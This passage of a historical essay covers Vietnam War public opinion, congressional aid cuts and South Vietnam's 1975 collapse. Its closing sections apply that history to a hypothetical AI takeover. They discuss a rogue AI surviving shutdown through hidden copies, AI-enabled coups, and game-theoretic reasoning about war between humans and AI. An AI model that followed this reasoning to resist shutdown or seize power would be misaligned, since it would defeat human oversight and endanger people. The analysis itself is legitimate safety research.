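| 1968 | 296,406 | 536,100 | 14,589 | 27,915 |
| 1969 | 283,586 | 475,200 | 9,414 | 21,833 |
| 1970 | 162,746 | 334,600 | 4,221 | 23,346 |
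| 1971 | 94,092 | 156,800 | 1,381 | 22,738 |
| 1972 | 49,514 | 24,200 | 300 | 39,587 |

Loss of hope fits the rise in opposition between 1969 and 1971 better than casualties do, since Nixon was bringing the troops home without a victory. The share of Americans who called the war a mistake rose from an average of 55 percent in 1969 and 1970 to 60 percent in 1971, according to Outside the Beltway's *Iraq Versus Vietnam*. If recent losses had been the main cause of opposition, it should have fallen as those losses did. The running total of deaths cannot explain much of the rise either, because it grew by only about 14 percent between the end of 1969 and the end of 1971, which by Mueller's method would add about one point of opposition.

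This explanation fits the early years less well. Most Americans still saw progress in November 1967, when support for the war was already far below its August 1965 level. Casualties or the length of the war more likely caused that first decline, although pollsters asked about progress too rarely to be sure. Both explanations could be true. Losses probably made people ask whether the war was worth it, and after Tet fewer believed that more losses would bring victory.

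### The disputed effect of the protests

Opponents of the war demonstrated throughout these years, but it is unclear whether they persuaded many people. Mueller suggested that the public's strong dislike of the protesters may have cancelled out whatever they gained by drawing attention to their case. Most protesters were young, yet in the polls young people were more likely than older people to support the war. Sidman and Norpoth found this pattern in Gallup's February 1968 survey even after controlling for education, race, sex and party.

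Miller replies that people can find protesters irritating and still start to question a policy because of them. He also points out that protest grew as the war went on, just as casualties did. If Mueller was willing to treat rising casualties as a cause of falling support, he needed a better reason to dismiss protest. The polls cannot show whether the protests turned people against the war, particularly since many voters associated them with long hair, drugs and urban riots.

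Mueller accepted that the antiwar movement might have influenced politicians even if it failed to persuade the public. Nixon gave this idea some support in his memoirs. In 1969 he had secretly threatened Hanoi with much greater force if it made no concessions by 1 November, and he wrote that the protests that autumn had probably destroyed the threat's credibility. Presidents have reasons to blame protesters for failed policies, but his account at least shows that he was paying attention to the protests.

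### How opinion reached policy

In July 1965, before the United States sent a large army, Under Secretary of State George Ball warned Johnson's other advisers that public support would fall as casualties mounted, as it had in Korea. They largely ignored him. Lorell and Kelley interviewed 13 former officials, most of them in 1982, and heard three main reasons why the warning was largely ignored: support for defending South Vietnam seemed very high, the officials thought the cause was important enough to keep it high, and they expected far fewer casualties than the war eventually caused.

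By 1967 civilians in the Defense Department were worrying that casualties were eroding support. After Tet, many prominent people concluded that the public would not support the war indefinitely. Johnson refused most of the troops General Wheeler had asked for and sent about 40,000. In March 1968 Senator Eugene McCarthy, who opposed the war, did unexpectedly well against Johnson in the New Hampshire primary. Less than three weeks later, on 31 March, Johnson announced that he would not run for re-election. He had other reasons too, including his health.

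The same speech limited the bombing of North Vietnam, but the air war as a whole grew. In the year after Tet began, American aircraft dropped 47 percent more bombs on Indochina than in the year before. The tonnage fell by 15 percent in the North, but rose by 64 percent in South Vietnam and by 94 percent in southern Laos. Monthly tonnage did not fall back to its earlier level until September 1969. Public opinion therefore limited the number of Americans in the war long before it limited the use of explosives, much as Caverley's theory predicts.

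In the spring of 1969, when an average of 275 Americans were dying in combat each week, Nixon ordered his commanders to hold down losses by fighting less aggressively on the ground, and he announced the first withdrawals. By 1971 about 16 South Vietnamese soldiers were dying in combat for every American. Fewer American deaths made the war easier to continue, though they did not make it popular again. Nixon won re-election in 1972 although a majority of Americans considered the war a mistake. French governments had also kept their war going for years by leaving most of the dying to others.

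Congress took longer to act than voters had taken to change their minds. By early 1971 it had barred American ground troops from Laos and Cambodia, but Nixon could still bomb both countries. After the Paris accords he shifted the bombing to Cambodia, where American aircraft dropped 257,465 tons of bombs in 1973, nearly half the total dropped on the country during the war. That summer Congress voted to cut off funding for American combat anywhere in Indochina, and the bombing stopped on 15 August.

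## Why South Vietnam fell in 1975

After Congress ended the American bombing in August 1973, South Vietnam had to fight with its own troops and whatever supplies Congress would pay for. It lasted another twenty months. Historians still argue about whether it fell because the Americans cut those supplies or because its own leaders ruined the army.

### The army the Americans left behind

Under Vietnamization, South Vietnam's forces grew from 819,219 men at the end of 1968 to 1,044,718 at the end of 1971. These totals, from *The War in Numbers*, include "ghost" soldiers, and relatively few of the real ones could meet an invasion. The Defense Department's official history *No Peace in Indochina* breaks down the army at the 1973 ceasefire into about 162,000 regular infantry, 288,000 men in supply, training and other support, and 525,000 in local forces that mostly guarded their home areas. The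 communists had about 148,000 combat troops in the South, nearly all of them free to attack.

In late 1972 Nixon rushed more than 105,000 pieces of equipment to Saigon, partly to reassure President Thieu. Nixon did not consult the Joint Chiefs, and much of the equipment went straight into storage. A year later, 52 percent of South Vietnam's air force personnel were still in training.

Keeping this army supplied was harder than equipping it. South Vietnam produced almost none of the fuel, shells or spare parts that its aircraft, trucks and artillery needed. According to the CIA and DIA, 38 percent of American military aid for the year to June 1975 was for ammunition, 12 percent for fuel, 12 percent for spare parts and almost none for new weapons for the ground forces. A cut in aid therefore soon reduced how much the army could fire, drive and fly.

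### The Paris accords and Nixon's promise

The accords of 27 January 1973 called for a ceasefire, the departure of American troops within 60 days and the release of American prisoners. Neither side could bring more troops into the South, though each could replace lost weapons one for one. North Vietnamese troops already there could stay, and the accords set no limit on what Moscow and Beijing could send to Hanoi. Saigon and the southern communists were supposed to form a council and organise elections, but could not agree on how.

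Thieu thought these terms would let Hanoi resume the war once the Americans had gone. Nixon threatened to sign without him, but also promised privately to "respond with full force" if North Vietnam broke the agreement.

Both sides broke the ceasefire immediately. Communist units had seized hamlets just before it began, hoping that international observers would confirm their gains, and South Vietnamese troops kept fighting afterward to retake the hamlets. More than 6,600 South Vietnamese soldiers died in the first three months. Meanwhile, Hanoi sent hundreds of tanks south.

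Kissinger wanted to bomb the Ho Chi Minh Trail in response. Nixon approved planning for the strikes but wondered whether it was worth sending aircraft to "knock out a few trucks and tanks". On 21 March his lawyer warned him that the Watergate scandal, which had begun with a burglary at the opposition's headquarters, threatened his presidency. That evening he postponed the strikes indefinitely. In April he bombed around one town in northern Laos but again did not bomb the Trail. Nixon had failed to keep his promise months before Congress made keeping it illegal, though he already knew he had little support there for more bombing.

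On 24 May 1973, Hanoi decided to return to war, according to *The Second Civil War, 1973–1975* (2024). Giap, who had opposed the offensives of 1968 and 1972, supported a new one because the Americans had left. His planners aimed to conquer the South by 1976. Congress had not yet banned the bombing or made its large cuts in aid, so those decisions did not cause Hanoi's return to war, though they may help explain why it won a year earlier than planned.

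### What Congress voted

The table follows the American fiscal year, which then ended on 30 June. The figures come from *No Peace in Indochina* and its sequel, the Defense Department's *The End of a Long War*.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Voted | Spending and deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Permission to shift up to $500 million from other accounts | Refused | The Pentagon had $1.3 billion left for all of Southeast Asia for the last five months |
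| 1974 | $2.1 billion, later lowered to $1.6 billion | A ceiling of $1.126 billion, including Laos | The Pentagon had almost stopped new spending by March 1974 |
| 1975 | $1.45 billion | $700 million | The Pentagon had committed half by December 1974 |
| 1975, extra aid | $300 million in January, raised to $722 million in April | Nothing | None |

*The Second Civil War* treats the $2.1 billion as the previous year's aid, which makes the 1974 ceiling look like a cut of almost half. The Defense Department's account shows that the $2.1 billion was Nixon's first request for 1974, so the comparison exaggerates that year's cut. Aid fell much more clearly in 1975.

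The $700 million for 1975 also had to cover costs that Congress had previously charged elsewhere, such as packing ammunition and running the American defence attaché's office in Saigon. *The Second Civil War* estimates that this left about $500 million for the South Vietnamese. The CIA and DIA's breakdown supports this estimate, with $170 million going to shipping, technical help and the attaché's office, and $530 million left over.

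Inflation reduced what the remaining aid could buy. After the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, the price of petrol in South Vietnam more than tripled from its 1972 level. The CIA and DIA estimated that ammunition cost 25 percent more in 1974 than in 1973. If all prices had risen at that rate, $500 million in 1974 would have bought what $400 million bought a year earlier.

Some legislators supported the cuts because they wanted to spend the money at home, some because they thought more aid would only prolong a discredited war, and others because they hoped to push Thieu into a compromise. They did not know that Nixon had promised Thieu generous aid in return for signing the accords.

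### What the shortages did

The South Vietnamese could have used their supplies more slowly if they had known about the cuts in time. In December 1973 the US Army suddenly cut off operating and maintenance funds for Vietnam for the rest of the fiscal year. Major General John Murray, the defence attaché, wanted to warn Saigon, but the ambassador, Graham Martin, refused because he thought the news would be too politically unsettling. The South Vietnamese kept ordering and using supplies at the usual rate. Orders took four months to arrive, so deliveries dried up in April 1974. In *Vietnam* (1985), William Le Gro, Murray's intelligence chief, gave his view that the supply system never recovered.

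By December 1974 South Vietnamese ground forces were using about half as much ammunition as before the ceasefire, and the air force about three quarters as much, although a Pentagon analysis found that the fighting had hardly eased. General Cao Van Vien, the head of the South Vietnamese general staff, had to cut artillery fire and flying time, and even bandages were short. Thieu had told his pilots not to lose aircraft, since the Americans might not replace them. When the pilots attacked communist depots at Loc Ninh in late 1973, they dropped their bombs from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, partly to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and often missed.

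Soldiers' families were also getting poorer. Consumer prices rose 65 percent in 1973, and the price of rice doubled after two poor harvests. The American departure made things worse by eliminating jobs. The United States had directly employed about 160,000 Vietnamese in 1969, but fewer than 20,000 by September 1973. In the summer of 1974, the attaché's office surveyed 6,600 servicemen. More than 90 percent said their pay did not cover their families' food, clothing and housing, and many took second jobs.

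Le Gro describes a young captain in the Airborne Division, one of the best in the army, who said officers no longer liked to punish men for leaving their units when they were worried about their families. Some desertions went unpunished. When the army disbanded nine Ranger battalions in the Mekong Delta and reassigned the men to the north, many deserted because they did not want to leave their home provinces. Le Gro also reports that some helicopter crews demanded money from ground troops to evacuate their wounded.

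### What Hanoi had in the same months

Hanoi was also receiving less military aid than in 1972. According to official Vietnamese figures, its allies delivered 49,246 tons of weapons, ammunition and technical equipment from 1973 to 1975. *The Second Civil War* says the North Vietnamese army was badly short of artillery shells. The CIA and DIA thought ammunition deliveries had recovered to the 1972 level by 1974, but warned that their estimates were weak.

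Without American bombers overhead, Hanoi could pave parts of the Trail and drive supplies south in daylight. Le Gro estimates that Hanoi's artillery and tanks in the South at least quadrupled in the year after the ceasefire. He thinks that by January 1974 it had enough supplies there to sustain an offensive like that of 1972 for more than a year. In March 1974 its commanders stepped up their attacks, partly to make the South Vietnamese use up ammunition.

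That summer they seized Thuong Duc, a district town west of Da Nang. The Airborne Division recaptured an important hill nearby after two months of fighting but could not retake the town. Giap took this as proof that his regular troops could now match Saigon's best units.

### The collapse

In December 1974 communist forces attacked Phuoc Long, a remote province on the Cambodian border, and on 6 January they captured its capital. The United States did not respond. Gerald Ford, who had become president when Nixon resigned in August, soon made clear that American forces would not fight in Vietnam again. Hanoi now planned a larger offensive for the spring, to prepare for victory in 1976.

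Its first target was Ban Me Thuot, a town at a crossroads in the southern highlands. South Vietnamese intelligence predicted the attack, but the regional commander, General Pham Van Phu, expected one on Pleiku, farther north, and kept a division there. The attack on Ban Me Thuot began early on 10 March. The town fell by the next morning, and a counterattack failed.

Thieu had few troops to send. He had ordered his army to hold the whole country because he thought giving up ground would damage morale. According to the Defense Department's account, he also felt safer from a coup when his units were far apart. His main reserves, the Airborne and Marine divisions, were already in the far north.

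On 14 March Thieu reversed this policy and told Phu to withdraw his regular troops from Pleiku and Kontum. The Defense Department describes this as a retreat to the more populous areas, while *The Second Civil War* says Phu was supposed to reach the coast and then turn back to recapture Ban Me Thuot. Thieu kept the plan secret from the communists and from possible plotters in his own army. His general staff therefore had no time to organise the retreat, and nobody told the local forces who were staying behind.

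The communists had cut the main roads, so Phu's troops took a little-used, barely passable road and had to stop to build a bridge. Civilians, including many of the soldiers' families, fled with them. Units became mixed up in the crowd, and communist troops attacked the column. Only about 20,000 of the 60,000 regular soldiers and 700 of the 7,000 Rangers reached the coast, along with perhaps 100,000 of the 400,000 civilians.

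The panic spread north. Thieu had called the Airborne Division back towards Saigon, and a rumour went round that he was giving the northern provinces to the communists. The army abandoned Hue, and about two million people crowded into the Da Nang area. Police left their posts and soldiers deserted. Da Nang fell at the end of March almost without a fight, less than three weeks after the attack on Ban Me Thuot.

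Some units still fought well. At Xuan Loc, northeast of Saigon, the 18th Division held off three attacking divisions for ten days from 9 April and then withdrew in good order. By then Hanoi was bringing most of its army towards the capital.

Ford had sent General Frederick Weyand, the army chief of staff, to assess what could still be done. Weyand recommended $722 million in military aid but called the chances of survival "marginal at best". On 9 April Ford's advisers agreed that more aid would buy time but not save Saigon. Ford asked Congress for the full amount the next day, partly so that Congress would share the blame. Weyand expected most of the supplies to take up to 45 days to arrive once the money was available. Saigon fell 20 days after Ford's speech, so even immediate approval would probably have come too late.

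Thieu resigned on 21 April. On 29 April, American helicopters evacuated 7,806 people. The next day, North Vietnamese tanks captured the presidential palace and South Vietnam surrendered.

### Whether Congress lost the war

Sorley puts much of the blame on the aid cuts, as does George Veith in *Black April* (2012). In *Abandoning Vietnam* (2004), James Willbanks, a military historian who served as an adviser at An Loc, puts more weight on corruption, poor leadership and Thieu's decisions, though he also thinks Washington abandoned its ally.

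Congress did not cut off aid altogether. Moïse points out that American military supplies were still reaching Saigon 48 hours before the end. The army also still had ammunition when it began retreating from the highlands in mid-March 1975. In late December 1974, American intelligence had estimated that, without more aid, the army's critical supplies would last another five to six months, or until at least late May.

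The cuts probably did more damage by changing what each side expected. A visit by American legislators in late February and early March convinced Thieu that Congress would not approve more aid, which helped persuade him to give up territory. Hanoi took the cuts as a sign that the Americans would not come back. This is the best argument for blaming Congress, but Thieu was still responsible for how he carried out the retreat. He had known about the reduced aid since the previous summer and could have pulled his troops back gradually, before the communists cut the roads.

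The same army, with many of the same faults, had sometimes fought well, and Willbanks's explanation has to account for that. American bombers had saved it from defeat in 1972, but in 1973 it won some battles without them. In the Mekong Delta, South Vietnamese Rangers and local troops wore down North Vietnam's 1st Division while a blockade kept rice from reaching it. By October Hanoi had broken up the division. South Vietnam won this victory before the worst shortages, so corruption and bad commanders alone cannot explain the collapse of 1975. But the division was already weak and hungry, so the victory does not show that the army could have stopped a full invasion.

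Other historians, including Jeffrey Kimball and Ken Hughes, argue that Nixon and Kissinger never expected South Vietnam to last. They say the two men wanted only a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and the communist victory, so that people would not blame them for the defeat. In a taped conversation in August 1972, Nixon doubted that South Vietnam could survive, and Kissinger said they needed a formula to hold it together for a year or two. The accords fit this aim because they let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South.

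Kissinger's argument for new bombing in the spring of 1973 is harder to explain, because he made it in private, whereas the administration's requests for aid may have been partly for show. Even then, he told officials that Nixon would not let Hanoi conquer the South, "particularly in 1973", which fits either view. Larry Berman argues in *No Peace, No Honor* (2001) that Nixon expected Hanoi to break the accords and meant to keep bombing, until Watergate made this impossible. The tape is good evidence that Nixon and Kissinger could accept South Vietnam's eventual defeat, but much weaker evidence that they had decided not to help it.

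Full aid would probably have delayed South Vietnam's defeat. With more fuel and ammunition, and less reason to think the Americans had abandoned him, Thieu might not have ordered the retreat in March. In January 1975 the Pentagon's analysts thought Saigon would lose outlying areas even with much more aid, but they did not expect a decisive communist advantage until 1976, the year Hanoi had planned to win.

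It is less likely that money alone could have saved the country. In December 1973, before the worst shortages, the head of the same Pentagon office warned that the army might not survive a large attack without American air support on the scale of 1972. William Colby, the director of the CIA, was more hopeful, and told a White House meeting in July 1974 that Hanoi could not defeat the South as long as American support stayed at that year's level. Nobody at the meeting discussed how many years the support would have to continue.

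## Whether an AI takeover would have anything like a war-weary public

Neither France nor the United States had to win in Vietnam to survive. Both could bring their soldiers home, and both had voters, legislators or officials who could insist on it. Some researchers fear that one or more AI systems will one day seize power from humans. If humans then had to hold out against a stronger attacker, as the Vietnamese communists did, it would matter whether that attacker could also tire of the fight.

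Five conditions helped make France and the United States stop fighting. Whether an AI would share them depends largely on whether it could keep its computers, factories and power supply running without human workers, which no AI can do today.

| Condition | France and the United States | An AI that still needs human workers | An AI that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could survive losing | Yes | Only if hidden copies survived | More likely, since it could rebuild without human help |
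| Its own people bore costs and could stop the war | Yes | Partly, because workers and allies could refuse to help | No |
| Could go home | Yes | No | No, unless it had bases that humans could not reach |
| Refused to use its full destructive power | Yes | Probably, to protect workers and industry | Only to protect its own equipment |
| Needed a working local government | Yes | Probably | No |

### An attacker that lives among its enemies

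Mack's argument began with the fact that the insurgents could not invade France or the United States. Humans could reach an AI much more easily. It would run in data centres in countries that humans govern, mostly on electricity from grids that humans operate. If it tried to take power and failed, its developers would probably shut it down or retrain it, and an army could bomb any data centre they had lost control of. The AI would have far more to lose than Johnson did. It would be more like the government in Saigon, which could not withdraw to another country as the Americans did.

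But an AI might be able to copy itself, which would give it a way to survive defeat that no government has. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes an exercise in Washington where AI experts and current and former officials played through a fictional crisis. When the AI in the game openly turned against humans, the players shut down AI around the world and unplugged the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost, because they expected it to rebuild its power by hacking, by manipulating people, or in some way they had not thought of.

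The exercise is evidence of what the players believed, since nobody had to show how the hidden AI would recover. The most capable systems need a lot of specialised hardware, and a few ordinary computers might run one very slowly or not at all. Still, an AI with surviving copies could try again after a failed takeover.

An AI in hiding would have more in common with the Viet Cong than with the American army. Kissinger's remark that the guerrilla wins if he does not lose would apply to the AI, while humans would have the large armies and impatient voters. Keeping computers switched off would cost companies and governments money every month, and with no visible enemy they might decide the danger had passed.

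Brian Colwell, writing on his personal website, also casts AI as the insurgent. He draws on theories of asymmetric war, including the work of David Galula, a French officer who wrote about counterinsurgency. He imagines a strong AI trying to win over a population for political ends, and describes propaganda, rumour and conspiracy theories as the usual tools of such wars. His sketch has little evidence behind it, but it points to a weakness in the comparison with Vietnam. People who hope humans could outlast an AI usually assume that humans would be the more patient side.

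### Losing machines instead of soldiers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on AI takeover, do not expect a long contest. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "We'd Lose" about a fight with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The chapter's online supplement calls trying to counter or contain such a system "a dicey affair". The chapter also takes up the objection that a superintelligence would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage. American opinion took years to turn against the war in Vietnam, but if a superintelligence could gain that advantage quickly, the war could end before either side grew tired.

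A reader commenting at The Argument, an online magazine, objects that being a better planner is different from getting your way, since many academics are much smarter than the people who run the country and their intelligence gives them almost no power. This is a fair objection to the idea that intelligence alone wins wars, but it applies less to an AI that also controlled weapons, money or factories.

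Even in a slower war, an AI fighting with machines would not have the losses that most upset Americans about Vietnam. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) compares public reactions to two American aircraft shot down over Bosnia in 1995. The pilot of one, Scott O'Grady, hid from enemy fighters for six days, and his rescue became a major news event. The other was a Predator drone, and its loss attracted much less attention.

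The United States had already lost many drones in Vietnam. Between 1964 and 1974, Firebee drones flew 3,435 missions over Southeast Asia, with an average survival rate of about 84 percent. If that was the share of missions that ended safely, about 550 drones were lost. The crews of the planes that launched and controlled them still faced some danger, but the Firebees carried nobody, so losing them added nothing to the casualty totals that Mueller compared with the polls.

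An AI would need metal, energy and factory time to replace its lost machines. Shortages could force it to pause, as they sometimes forced Hanoi to, but no bereaved families would press it to give up its aim.

In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), human governments also stop facing pressure from a war-weary public. Rival states give AI systems control of tens of millions of drones, with fixed rules for when to retaliate. Small border violations set off larger and larger attacks. Leaders find the process hard to reverse and fear looking weak if they try. The machines keep fighting even as the people they are supposed to defend begin to die out. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid. It depends on leaders making the drones very hard to call back, which they do not have to do.

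The security scholar Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, sees an AI's indifference to loss as a weakness. He writes that AI has "literally no skin in the game", while humans "are resolved to kill and die". He sees almost no chance that an AI will exceed humans at everything, because machines cannot supply the goals, values and judgement that guide a war.

Mack argues that great powers stopped fighting because the war was hurting them politically at home. An attacker with little at stake but no such political pressure would have no obvious reason to stop. So his argument doesn't imply that an AI would give up quickly, even if Lindsay is right that it would care about nothing. An AI trying to avoid being shut down would also have a great deal at stake, whatever it felt about it.

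### The workers an AI would still need

Lindsay's other objection implies that humans would have more leverage. He points out that AI depends on land, labour, capital and institutions, and he expects automated armies to need people more, because people must supply the judgement. Today people mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and replace broken servers. An AI that took power now would have to keep them working, so it could not destroy the cities they lived in. It would probably also need officials to distribute food, settle disputes and keep the railways running.

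This would give humans something like the power of a home front. Workers could strike, work slowly or damage equipment, and the AI would have to give up some of its aims or make them cooperate. French Indochina shows that either result is possible. A small army was enough to keep control while most people cooperated or saw no alternative, but a much larger one failed after 1946, when an organised movement could punish people for helping the French and reward them for refusing.

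An AI that controlled wages, food and medicine could offer rewards too. People who depended on it for their income or their children's medical treatment might have a reason to oppose its removal, even if they disliked it. Families in Long An had a similar reason to defend the party that had given them land.

Human helpers would also watch who was winning. Large numbers of soldiers deserted the French side in 1954 and the South Vietnamese army in 1975 once their leaders seemed to be giving up. An AI that had just suffered a serious defeat might lose its human allies in the same way, but they would have much less reason to desert while it was winning.

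This leverage would last only as long as the AI needed people. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, technology companies own enough robots by 2029 to mine the materials and build the factories for making more robots. When the companies come into conflict with their governments, employees who disagree with their company quit, leaving a more loyal workforce. The dates are fictional, but resignations could plausibly have the same effect in any organisation that no longer needs the people who quit.

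In a third story, nobody sets out to attack humanity. Robots take over nearly all work, and landowners find it more profitable to cover fields with solar panels than to grow food. People protest, but they no longer have jobs from which to strike or enough votes to matter. Machines quickly kill the few who rebel, and most of the rest starve. Guerrillas in Vietnam could live off villages that grew their own rice, but these people have lost the land that would have fed a resistance.

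An AI that no longer needed people would also have less reason to limit its violence. Unlike Johnson, it would not have to keep the support of Congress or voters. Arreguín-Toft's warning that attacks on civilians make a territory very hard to govern would matter little to an AI that wanted the land, energy or minerals and had no use for the inhabitants. The AI would also be immune to disease, whereas a company that releases deadly pathogens in one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories has to vaccinate its own staff first.

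Other powerful states could still threaten an AI's data centres, as China threatened American troops near its border. Humans could also prepare to destroy things the AI needed. *Surrendering with dignity*, an apparently tongue-in-cheek forum post that proposes giving AI the universe in return for Iceland, cites Switzerland, which set explosives in key tunnels and bridges before the Second World War in case Germany invaded. Such threats could work on an AI that relied on existing power lines and factories, but would be much less effective once it could build replacements quickly.

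### Allies that might change sides

Humans might also have AI systems on their side. In the Washington exercise, the players had shut down every AI that might have competed with the one in hiding. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* discusses whether this was a mistake, drawing on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. If humans can build AI systems that reliably share their goals, those systems should be able to use any strategy that a hostile AI can. The side with more computers and other resources would then have the advantage, and at first that would normally be the humans.

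According to the post, it would probably not be so simple. People might trust only AI systems that follow narrow orders, such as to shoot a particular robot, and these could be too slow against an opponent that ran its whole campaign at machine speed. To keep up, humans might have to let friendly AI systems run the war, which would leave humans dependent on those systems much as Saigon depended on Washington.

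A hostile group of AI systems might also split, as Portugal's dictatorship did over its wars in Africa. Systems from rival companies might have different aims and betray each other when it suited them. Copies of a single system seem less likely to do so because they would start with the same aims, although different tasks or instructions could still divide them. Nobody knows how stable such an alliance would be.

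### Whether the public objects less when machines fight

If people used AI to wage war or seize power, the attacking side would still include a human public. Critics of drones have long worried that the public will stop caring about wars in which none of its own soldiers can die. Walsh and Schulzke tested this idea on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Each was randomly assigned a mock news story about a plan to attack al-Qaeda camps in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers.

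The attack was popular in all three versions, and people supported it no more with drones than with crewed aircraft. People who read about paratroopers had about 28 percent lower odds of giving the plan their fullest support than people who read about drones. If 40 percent of the drone group had done so, for example, about 32 percent of the paratrooper group would have. People expected more American casualties with paratroopers but about the same chances of success and of civilian deaths, so concern for the soldiers probably explains the difference. A second experiment, with 1,202 online volunteers, had similar results.

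Even this modest effect may be an overestimate. A plan to use drones can suggest to readers that the place is too dangerous for troops, so those told about drones may have pictured a more dangerous war than those told about troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three further experiments in which people learned that the weather had decided the choice of weapon, and support for drones and ground troops no longer differed.

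Most of this evidence comes from Americans. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that existing experiments also tend to make terrorists the target, which may raise approval. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, tested Russian opinion and found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on support for a military intervention. Its model of a confrontation between major powers suggested that such weapons could still make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic cost and raising the political benefits of fighting. Robotic weapons may therefore make war more appealing to leaders than to voters.

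None of these experiments tests war-weariness, because they ask people about starting or supporting an attack and do not follow them through years of fighting. Walsh and Schulzke point out that the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq were all popular at first. Lower American losses after 1968 did not make the war in Vietnam popular again, but they gave Nixon more time to continue it. An army of machines could give a government even more time, though voters might turn against the war because of what the machines did. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes a study in which harm to civilians was the strongest cause of opposition to military strikes.

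### Soldiers who refuse, and machines that replace them

People who seize power at home do not need to win an election, but they have always needed others to carry out their orders. In April 1961 four French generals, including Navarre's predecessor Salan, seized Algiers to stop de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Their revolt collapsed within days, partly because many conscripts refused to follow them.

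*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state could order AI systems built to be loyal to him personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into software that an army later adopted. A small group could have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. Any of these would let a few people attempt a coup without the thousands of human soldiers who might have refused to support it.

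People could still resist at first by refusing to work, because the new rulers would need engineers, power workers and people to repair the machines. A general strike could hurt the rulers badly. But soldiers can stop a coup in its first hours, while a strike may take weeks to have much effect, and hungry strikers may give in before the rulers do. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. If this worked, a machine army could disobey illegal orders as the conscripts did in 1961, perhaps more reliably.

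A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use humans to control it. An AI with aims of its own could then take power from the new rulers. Diem faced a similar danger from his generals, but he at least had some loyal troops when they moved against him.

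## Whether an AI would count the cost of a fight

A government can tire of a war without pressure from voters. French officials tired of the war in Indochina partly because they had other uses for France's officers and money, as Mack would expect. An AI with no public could have a similar reason to avoid or end a fight. If it wanted to run experiments or build factories, a war could destroy energy supplies and machines it would have used for them.

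This restraint is weaker than public opinion in one respect. Voters can stop a war that their leaders still want, but an AI would stop only if it expected to do better by stopping, which depends on what would happen to it afterwards. France still had other goals to pursue after 1954. An AI that expected humans to shut it down after a truce would have no other use for its resources and might put them all into winning.

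### Why both sides can gain from a deal

Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to explain why most conflicts never become violent. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies it to humans and AI systems of roughly human ability. Suppose the two sides both want a stock of resources worth 100 units. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the fighting would destroy 20 units. Each side can then expect half of the remaining 80, or 40 units, from fighting. Any deal that gives humans between 40 and 60 units and the AI the rest is at least as good for both. (Goldstein's printed formula gives too narrow a range because it omits the 20 units that peace saves.)

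The two sides can miss such a deal if they misjudge their chances. If humans think they have an 80 percent chance of winning and the AI thinks it has a 60 percent chance, they expect 64 and 48 units from war. That adds up to 112, so no division of 100 units can satisfy both. A deal is still possible with some overconfidence, because war would leave only 80 units for the winner. In this example, the two estimates can add up to 125 percent before a deal becomes impossible.

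Goldstein thinks humans and AI would be unusually likely to misjudge each other. Test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from, and researchers cannot read an AI's plans from its inner workings. Some people might also assume that a machine could never beat them. Even after years of fighting in which each side could learn about the other, North Vietnam's leaders expected an uprising in 1968 that never came.

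If a war did start, the two sides might also find it harder to limit. In Korea, China and the United States kept the fighting on the peninsula without a formal agreement. Goldstein, drawing on Thomas Schelling, explains that enemies can settle on limits like this when both recognise an obvious line, such as a coast or a border, and expect the other to respect it. An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory of its own, so a rule against attacking them would protect only humans. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems some physical territory, partly to create lines that both sides could respect.

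### Why a growing AI could not keep its promise

Hanoi signed the Paris accords in January 1973 and decided in May to return to war, after the American troops had left. A deal between humans and an AI could fail in the same way if the AI became stronger after making it.

Suppose the resources now yield 100 units in each of ten periods. A war in the first period decides who gets everything from then on and, as before, destroys a fifth of it. With even odds, humans expect 400 units from fighting at once. If they make peace instead, the AI improves, and from the second period on it would win a war nine times out of ten. It could then expect 72 units a period from fighting and would accept no less, which leaves humans at most 28. Even if it gave them all 100 units in the first period, they would end up with only 352 units in total (100 + 9 × 28).

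Humans would therefore do better to attack at once, although an equal split of 500 units each would leave both sides better off than a war. The AI can offer that split, but humans have no reason to believe the offer, because the AI would gain by demanding more once the second period begins.

| Number of periods | What humans expect from fighting at once | The most they can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
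| 2 | 80 | 128 |
| 6 | 240 | 240 |
| 10 | 400 | 352 |

The AI's growth breaks the deal only if the future is long enough. Over two periods, the AI can make up for worse terms later by giving humans most of the first period's resources, but over ten it does not have enough to give. The speed of growth matters too. Goldstein cites James Fearon, one of the main developers of the bargaining model, who argues that rational enemies can keep adjusting their terms if power shifts gradually. A sudden jump in the AI's ability, or an AI that improves itself faster and faster, would make this much harder.

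Some compromises would shift the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in the next dispute, and so would humans who allowed the AI to improve itself. Goldstein proposes a cap on increases in AI ability, but this would work only if the AI accepted the cap or humans could enforce it.

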